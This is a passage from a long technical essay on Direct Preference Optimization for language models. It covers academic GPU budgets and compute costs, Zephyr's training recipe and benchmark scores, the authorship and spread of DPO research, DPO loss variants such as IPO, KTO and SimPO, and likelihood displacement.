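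Both samples are self-selected, and the Brown one is very small. People short of GPUs have more reason to answer a survey about them, which could exaggerate the shortage. Lee and colleagues call the disparities they found "more indicative than representative", and they received no responses from Africa. Neither team asked which training methods people used, so the surveys can't show that anyone chose DPO because of a small budget. They do show roughly how much computing power many researchers had. The two teams recruited differently, three years apart, and found about the same small number of GPUs per person, which makes that number easier to believe.

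### Accounts from laboratories

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded a workshop in May 2024 to plan shared national resources for AI research. Fifteen AI researchers and ten specialists in research computing attended. The *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarizes the computing power the researchers had at their home institutions. The participants had an interest in describing a shortage, but they gave specific counts of machines.

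At Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the strongest departments in the field, well over 200 active users shared 448 GPUs, mostly A6000s, or about two each if everyone worked at once. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas had four V100s, a model from 2017, and two A10s, and most of its GPUs came from industry collaborations. At Northeastern University, researchers in David Bau's lab developed methods on about one 48 GB GPU each, then moved to a handful of shared servers with eight A100s. One lab at the University of Florida had 20 A100s. Humphrey Shi's students at Georgia Tech and two other universities could use clusters of 50 to 100 GPUs. Internships and collaborations with companies could give them access to hundreds or thousands more, but often only during the internship and on projects the company supported.

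The number of GPUs on a campus also overstates what a student can use on a given day. Stella Yu of the University of Michigan reported that jobs needing several GPUs tended to sit in the shared queue and never start. This is a bigger obstacle for full PPO than for DPO with LoRA, which can start as soon as one GPU is free.

National supercomputers helped less than one might expect. Researchers had to submit a proposal describing the work and its expected results, which is hard to do for exploratory experiments, and then wait in a queue regardless of conference deadlines. Many preferred a small machine of their own. Gil and Jha conclude that available hardware influences what researchers choose to study, but this was the participants' shared impression and was not measured.

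Resources also varied widely between institutions. In *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025) counted 2,241 GPUs in the clusters of eight universities and the national research agency CSIRO in October 2024, for more than 6,000 researchers in all disciplines. Monash University had 490 GPUs, the University of Sydney had 108, all of them V100s, and the University of Western Australia had 38.

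The Brown respondents described even wider differences. One in Oman said GPUs were hard to find in the Middle East, and one in Switzerland expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. That professor had as many GPUs as the typical respondent, but four RTX 3090s have 96 GB of memory in total, while four A100s have 320 GB. The difference in memory affects which experiments are possible.

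### What four GPUs could run

Ten or twenty runs is a modest total for a paper, since a researcher has to tune each method and baseline and ideally repeat the best settings with different random seeds.

Training the 7B model Zephyr with DPO took 32 to 64 GPU-hours, or 8 to 16 hours on four A100s if the work divides evenly. The networks fit in the GPUs' memory with plenty of room for activations.

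Zhu and colleagues' PPO runs at the same size took 760 to 960 GPU-hours on H100s, or 8 to 10 days on four of them. Few academics had H100s in 2024, so the figure needs converting to A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated pretraining times from short timed runs, and found four H100s about 2.5 times as fast as four A100s for a model of 6.9 billion parameters. PPO also involves generating text, which depends on memory speed, so the gap is probably smaller and a factor of two seems reasonable. That gives 16 to 20 days on four A100s, with memory tight.

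The table applies the same arithmetic to other published runs, all on four A100s.

| Experiment | Source of the timing | One run | Ten runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with LoRA, 7B | Rashid and colleagues | 4 hours, on one GPU | 11 hours | 19 hours |
| DPO, 7B | Zephyr | 8–16 hours | 3–7 days | 7–13 days |
| PPO, 2.8B, 10,000 answers | Rashid and colleagues | 29 minutes | 5 hours | 10 hours |
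| PPO with a verifier, 4B | Li and colleagues | 4 days | 40 days | 81 days |
| PPO, 7B | Zhu and colleagues | 16–20 days | 5–7 months | 11–13 months |

A student who could book four A100s for several days could finish ten full DPO runs in one or two bookings. A single PPO run like Li and colleagues' would take a whole booking, and one like Zhu and colleagues' would not finish in that time. Better code would shorten the longest runs considerably, but a student in 2023 was more likely to have slower code.

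These budgets were large enough for small PPO experiments. Twenty short PPO runs on a 2.8B model take less time than twenty LoRA runs of DPO on a 7B model. A student could study PPO at that scale if 10,000 generated answers were enough to show an effect and the student could get the code to work.

Even DPO is slow on cheaper cards. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take almost five times as long to train on four A6000s as on four A100s, and ten times as long on four RTX 3090s. If DPO slows down by the same factor, twenty full runs like Zephyr's would take one to two months on the A6000s. They would take more than two months on the RTX 3090s, and part of the training state would have to be moved to ordinary memory because the cards' combined 96 GB is too little. The practical choice for someone with those cards was LoRA or a smaller model. DPO with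 LoRA on a 7B model can just about run on a single 24 GB card.

Amazon's five-year price works out to about $1.86 per A100-hour. At that rate, twenty DPO runs like Zephyr's would cost $1,200 to $2,400, and twenty like Li and colleagues' would cost about $14,000. Short rentals cost more per hour. The larger sum is a serious expense for a student project, while the smaller is less than the cost of many trips to overseas conferences. Most of the Brown respondents, however, had no cloud budget to cover either.

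### Public and university machines by late 2026

Some academics can now use far more than four GPUs, although the new machines came too late to affect what people chose to study in 2023 and 2024. The clearest example is the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), which gives researchers free time on two supercomputers. The government's page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with an H100-generation GPU, for Isambard-AI in Bristol and 1,024 Intel GPUs for Dawn in Cambridge.

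Applicants can request up to 10,000 GPU-hours within three months through the Gateway route, according to an archived copy of *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. That is equivalent to running four or five GPUs continuously, and would cover ten to thirteen PPO runs as long as those Zhu and colleagues reported, or more than 150 DPO runs like Zephyr's. The national funding agency's notice *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* offered larger projects 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. In 2026 the government's *AI open access call* raised the maximum to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, with up to 8 million available in total. The minimum request is 50,000, so the call can support at most 160 projects, but each would have enough compute for the PPO sweep that was not feasible on four A100s.

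Isambard-AI opened in July 2025 and served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said use had exceeded expectations because "demand was pent up".

The consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's first phase for the government. It counted 414 projects from 43 universities and found that capacity had met demand in the period it studied, as Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*. But demand was already starting to strain capacity as the government also gave computing time to start-ups. Another consultancy, Technopolis, estimated that national facilities provide just under a third of the advanced computing that UK academics use. Its survey probably over-represents people who already use these facilities,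 so the true share may be lower.

In October 2026, Times Higher Education reported that AI research was straining Australia's supercomputers and pushing academics toward private facilities that might not suit their needs (*Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand*).

In the United States, the NSF leads the National AI Research Resource pilot, which combines computing time from public centers and companies. The public centers had little spare capacity when the pilot began. Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh, one of the national systems that Gil and Jha describe, had 280 V100 GPUs in 2024 and supported 1,360 projects in about a year, though not all of them needed GPUs.

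Rich universities have also built their own clusters. Harvard's Kempner Institute, which began with a $500 million gift from Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has 1,144 GPUs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). More than 800 of them are H100s or H200s. Under the institute's standard rules, one user can use 16 GPUs at once, the number that the Zephyr team used, and one account can use 96. On 16 H100s, a PPO run like Zhu and colleagues' takes two to two and a half days, so twenty runs, one after another, take about six or seven weeks. Harvard is considering a second cluster of similar size for the whole university but has not decided how much to spend. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the institute, called demand for GPUs at Harvard "essentially infinite" and said that projects occupying many GPUs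 for months had been largely absent from academia.

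## How fast DPO spread and who wrote the papers

The first popular model trained with DPO appeared about five months after the method was published. The literature then grew quickly, and by March 2025 a survey of DPO research covered about 168 works. University groups wrote many of them, but researchers at Google published some of the earliest follow-ups, before there was an easy recipe to follow, so small academic budgets cannot fully explain DPO's spread.

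### May to November 2023

Rafailov and colleagues posted the DPO paper on 29 May 2023. Earlier that month, a Google team had posted SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), which also trains a model directly on better and worse answers. Its loss pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and a second term keeps a known good answer probable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two more methods from about the same time. RRHF uses a reward model to rank several answers and trains on the ranking, and PRO learns from an ordered list of answers.

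All three avoid reinforcement learning, but none caught on as DPO did. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes SLiC-HF's fate to "a combination of luck and effectiveness". That is hard to check, but cost alone does not easily explain the difference. If avoiding reinforcement learning were enough to make a method popular, SLiC-HF, which Google researchers published a few weeks before DPO, should have had at least as good a start.

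Little happened with DPO that summer. According to Lambert, it took people until about the fall to find suitable data and settings. Lambert was an author of both Zephyr and Tülu 2, the models that ended the lull, so the account is first-hand, but Lambert also has a stake in how much those models mattered.

The first research follow-ups to DPO appeared before a popular model had been trained with it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, dates RSO, a method for choosing better training pairs, to 13 September 2023, and IPO, which changes the loss to reduce overfitting, to 18 October. Google researchers wrote both papers. Several members of the RSO team had also worked on SLiC-HF, so they were continuing research they had started before DPO appeared.

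### Zephyr

Hugging Face released Zephyr, the model that made DPO popular, in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) trained it without any new human labels.

They started from Mistral 7B, an open model that they considered the best of its size. For SFT they used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million conversations that GPT-3.5 Turbo generated. They first trained on the whole set, but the resulting model made capitalization errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team then fixed the capitalization in the data, filtered out unhelpful conversations and trained on the remaining 200,000 or so.

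For DPO they used UltraFeedback, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 preference pairs per step. They trained the final model for three passes over the data, about 6,000 steps. The peak learning rate was $5\times10^{-7}$, one fortieth of their SFT rate. Someone who reused a normal SFT learning rate would have set it far too high, which fits Lambert's account of the slow summer.

A typical run of two to four hours on 16 A100s would have cost $60 to $120 at Amazon's five-year price. The team did not try LoRA but expected it to give similar results.

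Tunstall and colleagues evaluated the model on two chat benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows some of the scores they reported.

| Model | Parameters | Preference training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 7B | DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |
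| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | None | 6.84 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 7B | PPO | 6.19 | 87.8% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70B | RLHF | 6.86 | 92.7% |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | None | 7.71 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 70B | PPO | – | 95.6% |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | RLHF | 8.99 | 95.3% |

People noticed that after a few hours of DPO, Zephyr had beaten Meta's Llama 2-Chat, an RLHF model ten times its size, by 7.34 to 6.86 on MT-Bench. But Mistral-Instruct had already reached 6.84 with no preference training, so most of the surprise came from how good Mistral 7B was. Zephyr's SFT data and DPO together account for roughly the last half point. Tunstall and colleagues found that the SFT stage was essential, because a model that skipped it and went straight to DPO performed terribly.

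GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also graded Zephyr, which was trained on those ratings. Some of Zephyr's gain may therefore reflect a better match to GPT-4's preferences in particular.

These scores also don't show whether DPO was better than PPO. Zephyr beat the 7B version of Xwin-LM by a wide margin, but Xwin-LM had a different base model, Llama 2. The 70B version, also trained with PPO, had the highest AlpacaEval score in the table, slightly above GPT-4's. So at least one team had PPO working on a large open model that autumn.

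Zephyr was much worse than the leading proprietary models at mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues also state that they did not consider safety, such as whether the model would produce harmful text or give illegal advice. They focused on helpfulness, and suitable safety data would have been harder to build from the output of public models.

### What other groups could copy

The Zephyr team released its code, models, data and tutorials through a public repository called the Alignment Handbook. A student could start from a run that worked and change one thing, without first finding a learning rate or building a dataset.

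UltraFeedback was probably the most valuable part. Its creators collected about 64,000 prompts and had four language models answer each one. GPT-4 then rated the answers on criteria such as honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed the instructions. This produced around 256,000 rated answers, which anyone could download without paying for the ratings. To turn them into preference pairs, Tunstall and colleagues took the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Random choice gave more varied and more difficult pairs than always using the worst answer.

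A second survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes UltraFeedback as a dataset for training reward models, so it could serve PPO just as well, and its success with DPO was partly an accident of timing. Lambert calls UltraFeedback the first prominent open dataset of synthetic preferences and says it "helped kickstart the DPO era". People soon made datasets with DPO in mind. Of the 35 training datasets that Xiao and colleagues list, 14 have "DPO" in their names. Some are tiny, such as one for creative writing that has 918 rows.

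The Zephyr team used TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), an open Hugging Face library that dates from 2020. TRL began as a tool for reinforcement learning, so it also served people who wanted to use PPO, but they lacked a recipe that was as dependable as Zephyr's and needed as little compute.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, followed with Tülu 2 in November 2023. Its largest DPO model provided early evidence that the method worked at 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the scale that Rafailov and colleagues had tested.

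*Curry-DPO*, a March 2024 paper that appears in Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, shows the effect on research. Almost everything in the experiment except the idea came from work that others had already released. The researchers took Zephyr-7B, made several preference pairs from each prompt, and trained on the easy pairs before the hard ones. Their model scored 7.43 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for the original Zephyr. They also tested on UltraFeedback prompts.

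Four A100s could run Zephyr's recipe overnight. PPO had no comparable starting point that cost about $100 and fit into a student's week.

### Measuring the wave

The DPO paper gained early recognition in December 2023, when the NeurIPS machine-learning conference named it one of two runners-up for its main-track award, according to Analytics Vidhya's *11 Outstanding Papers Presented at NeurIPS* (2023). Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards* that the conference had accepted 3,540 of 13,300 submissions. The award gave people a reason to read the paper, whatever their budgets.

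At that point the paper had relatively few citations. A slide from a machine-learning group at Peking University, dated 12 January 2024, lists 136 for Rafailov and colleagues, without a source for the number. By March 2026, DPO was the second most influential paper from NeurIPS 2023 in Paper Digest's ranking, which uses citations in research papers and patents (*Certificate of Recognition*, 2026). A ranking within one conference is more informative here than a raw total, because the enormous growth of AI research in those years raised citation counts for the other 3,539 papers too. The increase was uneven, however, and papers about language models had an advantage over papers about robot arms, for example.

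Lambert says that Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models from that autumn "opened the floodgates" of research. In the March 2025 version of their survey, Liu and colleagues sort about 168 works into a taxonomy, about one for every four days in the 22 months since the DPO paper. These include analyses as well as new methods, and a few works, such as RRHF, that don't really descend from DPO. About 25 of the 168 concern online versions, which give up much of DPO's compute advantage. In the other survey, which covers work up to September 2025, Xiao and colleagues give the formulas of about 20 variants in a table they describe as partial.

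There were so many methods that some shared names. The taxonomy by Liu and colleagues lists three different methods called CPO, three called SPO, and a GRPO unrelated to DeepSeek's.

Both surveys arrange the literature by topic, so they show how much there was but not how fast it grew. Measuring growth would require the number of arXiv papers that mention DPO each year as a share of all papers on language models. The share matters because the whole field was growing fast. ICLR (2025), another large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 submissions, 60% more than the year before, so a topic that kept the same share of submissions would also have grown by 60%. Many papers mention DPO only as a baseline or a routine training step, so a simple text search would overcount research about the method.

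The number of Hugging Face models tagged "DPO" would reflect hobbyists' enthusiasm more than what researchers chose to study. Anyone can upload a model, and people often post compressed or merged copies of existing ones.

Even at its height, DPO was a modest part of machine learning. If ICLR had accepted all 168 works in the survey in 2025, they would have made up less than 5% of the conference. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview* lists the eight most common keywords among submissions, and DPO is not one of them. The least common of the eight, "Diffusion Models", appears on 161 papers, so no single spelling of DPO can have appeared on more than 1.4% of submissions. Reinforcement learning remained a common topic, appearing as a keyword on 436 papers when its two capitalizations are combined. Much of that work concerns games, robots or theory rather than language models, so the count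 does not show how many people studied PPO for chat models.

Researchers kept publishing DPO variants after 2024. The later papers in Hugging Face's list often apply DPO to new tasks, including image generation, code repair and describing pictures for blind users. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, which applies the preference comparison at each step of generation, appeared at ICML 2026. Its authors call their method ADPO, the same name as two methods in the 2025 survey.

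### Universities and companies

Rafailov and the five coauthors of the original DPO paper were all at Stanford, and one of them, Stefano Ermon, was also at CZ Biohub, a nonprofit research institute. In 2024, three of the six wrote a paper with Ryan Park on a variant that addresses DPO's tendency to favor long answers, according to the dblp bibliography.

Authorship of the variants is more mixed. Xiao and colleagues name five improved versions of DPO in their introduction, a convenient sample of well-known ones. The table lists the institutions on each paper.

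| Variant | First version | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | October 2023 | Google DeepMind |
| CPO | January 2024 | Johns Hopkins University, Microsoft |
| KTO | February 2024 | Stanford University, Contextual AI |
| ORPO | March 2024 | KAIST |
| SimPO | May 2024 | University of Virginia, Princeton University |

Two of the five papers come from universities alone, two from a university and a company together, and one from a company alone. Five papers are far too few to estimate a percentage. Choosing them because they are well known also isn't neutral, since a company's name may have helped a paper become well known.

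More company papers are easy to find. Google researchers wrote LiPO, which learns from ranked lists, and LinkedIn researchers wrote AlphaPO, which changes the shape of the implicit reward. The code for *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) is in a repository of the Japanese company CyberAgent, and Apple's research site lists *TIS-DPO* by Liu, Bai and colleagues. Michael Santacroce, who led the Microsoft work on fitting PPO into less memory, later co-wrote Direct Nash Optimization, one of the variants that Lambert lists. These examples show that well-funded companies took part, but not how large a part, because they came from a search for company papers. Alibaba researchers also co-wrote both surveys.

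Company authors are common in AI research generally. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) classified 20,549 papers from two other large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023, and found that 1,919 of them, about 9%, had both university and company authors. At ICLR 2025, Google was the second most common affiliation after Tsinghua University, according to Paper Copilot. So one would expect to see company names on DPO papers, as on papers about almost any popular topic. To argue that DPO was unusually academic, someone would have to show that company authors were rarer on DPO papers than on comparable PPO papers.

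The Google papers are the hardest to explain by a shortage of hardware. Google could run PPO on large models, and its researchers worked on offline methods both before and after DPO appeared. They may have found the mathematics interesting, or wanted something more stable than PPO. Limited compute could still have played a role, because even a company with many chips does not give every researcher as many as they want.

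The affiliations on a joint paper also do not show what the company contributed. When a student writes a paper during an internship, the company may supply the GPUs, the idea or only a second affiliation. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics led most of the collaborations in their data, but this does not show whose computers they used.

Publication counts also don't show why researchers chose DPO. If budgets drove the choice, preference-learning researchers with few GPUs should have picked DPO over PPO more often than those with many GPUs did in the same period. Testing this would require knowing how many GPUs each group had, which affiliations don't reliably indicate. A researcher listed under "Stanford University" might have had one shared A6000 or used a company's cluster for a summer.

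## What the DPO variants changed

Most DPO variants change one or two terms of the loss and keep everything else, including the fixed dataset. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than ten of these losses and found only seven kinds of change. Some researchers had unknowingly proposed changes that overlapped with earlier work.

Some shorthand makes the losses easier to compare. For the chosen answer, $\ell_c$ is the log-probability under the model being trained, $n_c$ is the length in tokens, and $a_c = \ell_c/n_c$ is the average log-probability per token. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same answer from $\ell_c$ gives $h_c$. The subscript $r$ marks the same quantities for the rejected answer. DPO's loss depends only on the margin $m = h_c - h_r$.

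| Method | Fault it addresses | Loss | Cost compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | – |
| IPO | Near-certain preferences | $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Same |
| Conservative DPO | Wrong labels | $-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Same |
| Robust DPO | Wrong labels | $\frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m) + \epsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m)}{1-2\epsilon}$ | Same |
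| KTO | Need for pairs | Good answer: $\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma(\beta(h-z_0))\right]$; bad answer: $\lambda_U\left[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h))\right]$ | Extra forward pass, cheaper labels |
| CPO | Reference model | $-\log\sigma(\beta(\ell_c-\ell_r)) - \lambda\ell_c$ | No reference model |
| ORPO | Reference model, separate SFT | $-a_c - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} - \log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\right)$, with $p = e^{a}$ | No reference model or SFT stage |
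| SimPO | Reference model, answer length | $-\log\sigma(\beta(a_c-a_r)-\gamma)$ | No reference model |
| Length-normalized DPO | Answer length | $-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{h_c}{n_c}-\frac{h_r}{n_r}\right)\right)$ | Same |
| R-DPO | Answer length | $-\log\sigma(\beta m + \alpha(n_c-n_r))$ | Same |
| Offset DPO | Strength of preference | $-\log\sigma(\beta m-\Delta)$ | Same, but needs ratings |

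### Near-certain preferences and wrong labels

If everyone prefers the blotting advice to the remark about grapes, the Bradley-Terry model can only represent that 100% agreement with an infinite difference in reward. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows. At the optimum, the remark has zero probability however large $\beta$ is, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model has no effect.

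Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that ordinary datasets create this problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer but the dataset records only one person's choice, the recorded preference is 100%. They argue that RLHF suffers less because, in practice, reward models underfit such data and never reach infinite scores.

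Their remedy, IPO (Identity Preference Optimization), gives the margin a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalizes overshooting as much as falling short. If two answers start at 50% each and one always wins, DPO raises the winner's probability to 100% at any $\beta$. IPO stops at 99% for $\beta = 0.1$, 62% for $\beta = 1$ and 51% for $\beta = 10$, so $\beta$ again controls how far the model moves from its starting point. The team worked at Google DeepMind, but they tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. They used a virtual machine with four processor cores and 32 GB of memory, so a student could have run the same experiments on a good laptop.

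A fixed target has its own fault, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes. In the wine example, the remark's log-probability starts six points above that of the blotting advice. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a margin of 5, so training closes only five of those points. The loss is then zero, but the remark is still more probable than the advice.

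Conservative DPO allows for wrong labels by treating each one as correct with probability $1-\epsilon$. The loss then reaches its minimum at the margin $m$ where $\sigma(\beta m) = 1-\epsilon$, which is about 22 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. IPO is closely related. *C2-DPO* (2025) rewrites it as classification with soft labels of $\sigma(1/2)$ and $\sigma(-1/2)$, or 62% and 38%, as if every annotator were only slightly sure.

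Robust DPO also assumes an error rate $\epsilon$, but subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels. Its loss, averaged over noisy data, equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean data. The margin on a single pair can still keep growing, because the gradient there never falls to zero. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) presents a later method that adjusts the target margin during training, and compares it with robust DPO among other baselines.

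### Good and bad answers without pairs

A company with a chatbot can collect thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers much more easily than comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss for these single-answer ratings. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

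In KTO that point is $z_0$, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall. The loss falls when a good answer's $h$ rises above $z_0$ or a bad answer's $h$ drops below it. Estimating $z_0$ properly would require new samples from the model, which is slow. KTO instead matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same batch, averages $h$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This takes one extra forward pass.

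The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so an example far from $z_0$ has little influence on training. That helps if the label is wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that KTO may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for an imbalance between good and bad answers. In one test the team discarded 90% of the good answers, leaving about one for every ten bad ones, and set $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 and $\lambda_U$ to 1.

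KTO mainly saves on labels, and academics had less to gain from that than companies did because the standard public datasets already came as pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues had to split those pairs into good and bad answers to run most of their experiments.

### Dropping the reference model and the SFT stage

CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) removes the reference model's log-probabilities and adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\ell_c$, to keep the chosen answer probable. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) compares the odds of the two answers, using the average probability per token. The first term of its loss is an SFT loss, so a pretrained model can learn to answer and learn preferences in a single run, but *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports better results from ORPO when training starts from an SFT model.

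SimPO, the method Meng and colleagues proposed, uses the average log-probability per token as the reward and trains the model to score the chosen answer at least $\gamma$ above the rejected one. A model generates text without a reference model, and this average is close to what determines which text it generates. They found that in almost half of the training pairs a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, the rejected answer still had the higher average log-probability.

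The hardware savings over DPO are small. SimPO took about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. Meng and colleagues add in a footnote that DPO can match SimPO's memory use if it runs the reference model separately. DPO had already removed most of the computation and memory that PPO needed, so later variants had much less left to save.

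SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in its loss keeps the model close to where it started. Meng and colleagues rely on a low learning rate and varied data to prevent drift, and they warn that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

### Answer length and strength of preference

Because $h$ is a sum over tokens, long answers tend to have a larger effect on the DPO gradient than short ones. DPO models sometimes write answers much longer than either answer in their training pairs. Length-normalized DPO divides each $h$ by the number of tokens. SimPO also uses an average, and when Meng and colleagues replaced it with a sum, the model wrote long, repetitive text.

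R-DPO, which three of DPO's original authors developed with Ryan Park, keeps DPO's sum of token log-probabilities and adds a correction equal to $\alpha$ times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer is 200 tokens longer and $\alpha = 0.01$, the correction is 2, which cuts the pair's gradient weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.12. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which the chosen answer is longer.

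DPO also treats a slight preference like a strong one. A pair rated 9 and 8 out of 10 gets the same loss as one rated 9 and 2. Offset DPO subtracts an amount $\Delta$ that grows with the difference in ratings, so the second pair needs a wider margin to reach the same loss. This takes no more computing power, but the dataset must include ratings, not just which answer won.

Other variants depart further from the original setting. Liu and colleagues describe MinMax-DPO, which minimizes how badly the model serves the worst-off group of annotators, so that the majority's preferences don't decide everything. Xiao and colleagues point out that DPO penalizes a whole chain of reasoning for one wrong step, so some variants compare individual steps or tokens instead.

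### One pair under three losses

In code, DPO, IPO and SimPO differ by a line each:

```python
m = (logp_c - ref_c) - (logp_r - ref_r)

dpo   = -logsigmoid(beta * m)
ipo   = (m - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2
simpo = -logsigmoid(beta * (logp_c / len_c - logp_r / len_r) - gamma)
```

The table compares DPO, IPO and SimPO on the wine pair, using the four states from the earlier DPO example and one more. The calculations use assumed lengths of 20 tokens for the blotting advice and 12 for the remark. DPO and IPO use $\beta = 0.1$. SimPO uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, both within the ranges Meng and colleagues recommend.

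| State of the model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin $m$ | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −42 | −36 | 0 | 0.693 | 25 | 0.371 |
| Moved the right way | −40 | −41 | 7 | 0.403 | 4 | 0.148 |
| Moved the wrong way | −45 | −35 | −4 | 0.913 | 81 | 0.540 |
| Both answers less probable | −44 | −45 | 7 | 0.403 | 4 | 0.116 |
| Far apart | −38 | −60 | 28 | 0.059 | 529 | 0.006 |

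Comparing the sizes of the losses across columns is not very informative, but comparing their order within each column is. The DPO and SimPO losses are lowest in the last row, where the answers are furthest apart, while the IPO loss is by far the highest there. Even from the second row, IPO would shrink the margin from 7 to 5, which would again make the remark about grapes more probable than the good advice.

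Some of this difference comes from the settings. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) treats DPO and IPO as one family, in which the loss can be any convex function of $\beta m$. Near a margin of zero, any smooth loss in the family approximates IPO's squared loss. For DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, the approximating squared loss has a target margin of 20, so IPO with the same $\beta$ is much more cautious.

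SimPO starts with a fairly low loss because the blotting advice already has the higher average log-probability per token, −2.1 against −3.0. More worryingly, its loss is lower in the fourth row, where the good answer has become less likely, than in the second, where that answer has become more likely.

### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers the loss but leaves the chosen answers less probable, on average, than before training. Earlier papers had reported that this often happens with DPO. The lost probability has to go to other answers. This is harmless if it moves from "blot the stain" to "dab the stain", but it can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

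A small invented example shows how. A model answers a question with "No" 85% of the time, "Never" 10% and "Yes" 5%, and the training pair prefers "No" to "Never". Each word has a vector, and its score depends on how well that vector matches the model's internal state. Suppose training can move the state only along one dimension, from negative to positive, on which "Never" sits at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. "No" is on the positive side of "Never", so the way to separate them is to move the state in the positive direction. A move of one unit changes the three scores by −3, −2 and +2, with these results:

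| Word | Position | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (rejected) | −3 | 10% | 1% |
| No (chosen) | −2 | 85% | 24% |
| Yes | +2 | 5% | 75% |

The margin has grown by 1, and the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ has fallen from 0.693 to 0.644. By that measure training is going well, although the model now answers "Yes" three times out of four.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models when they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on one prompt at a time, using single-word answers. They repeated each experiment on ten prompts. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. Other researchers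 had blamed displacement on long answers or on conflicts between training examples, but these experiments had neither.

The explanation is that similar answers have similar vectors. Their common part cancels when training pushes one up and the other down, and what remains may point toward something unrelated to either. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure that they call the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

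$$\text{CHES} = H_c\cdot H_r - \lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

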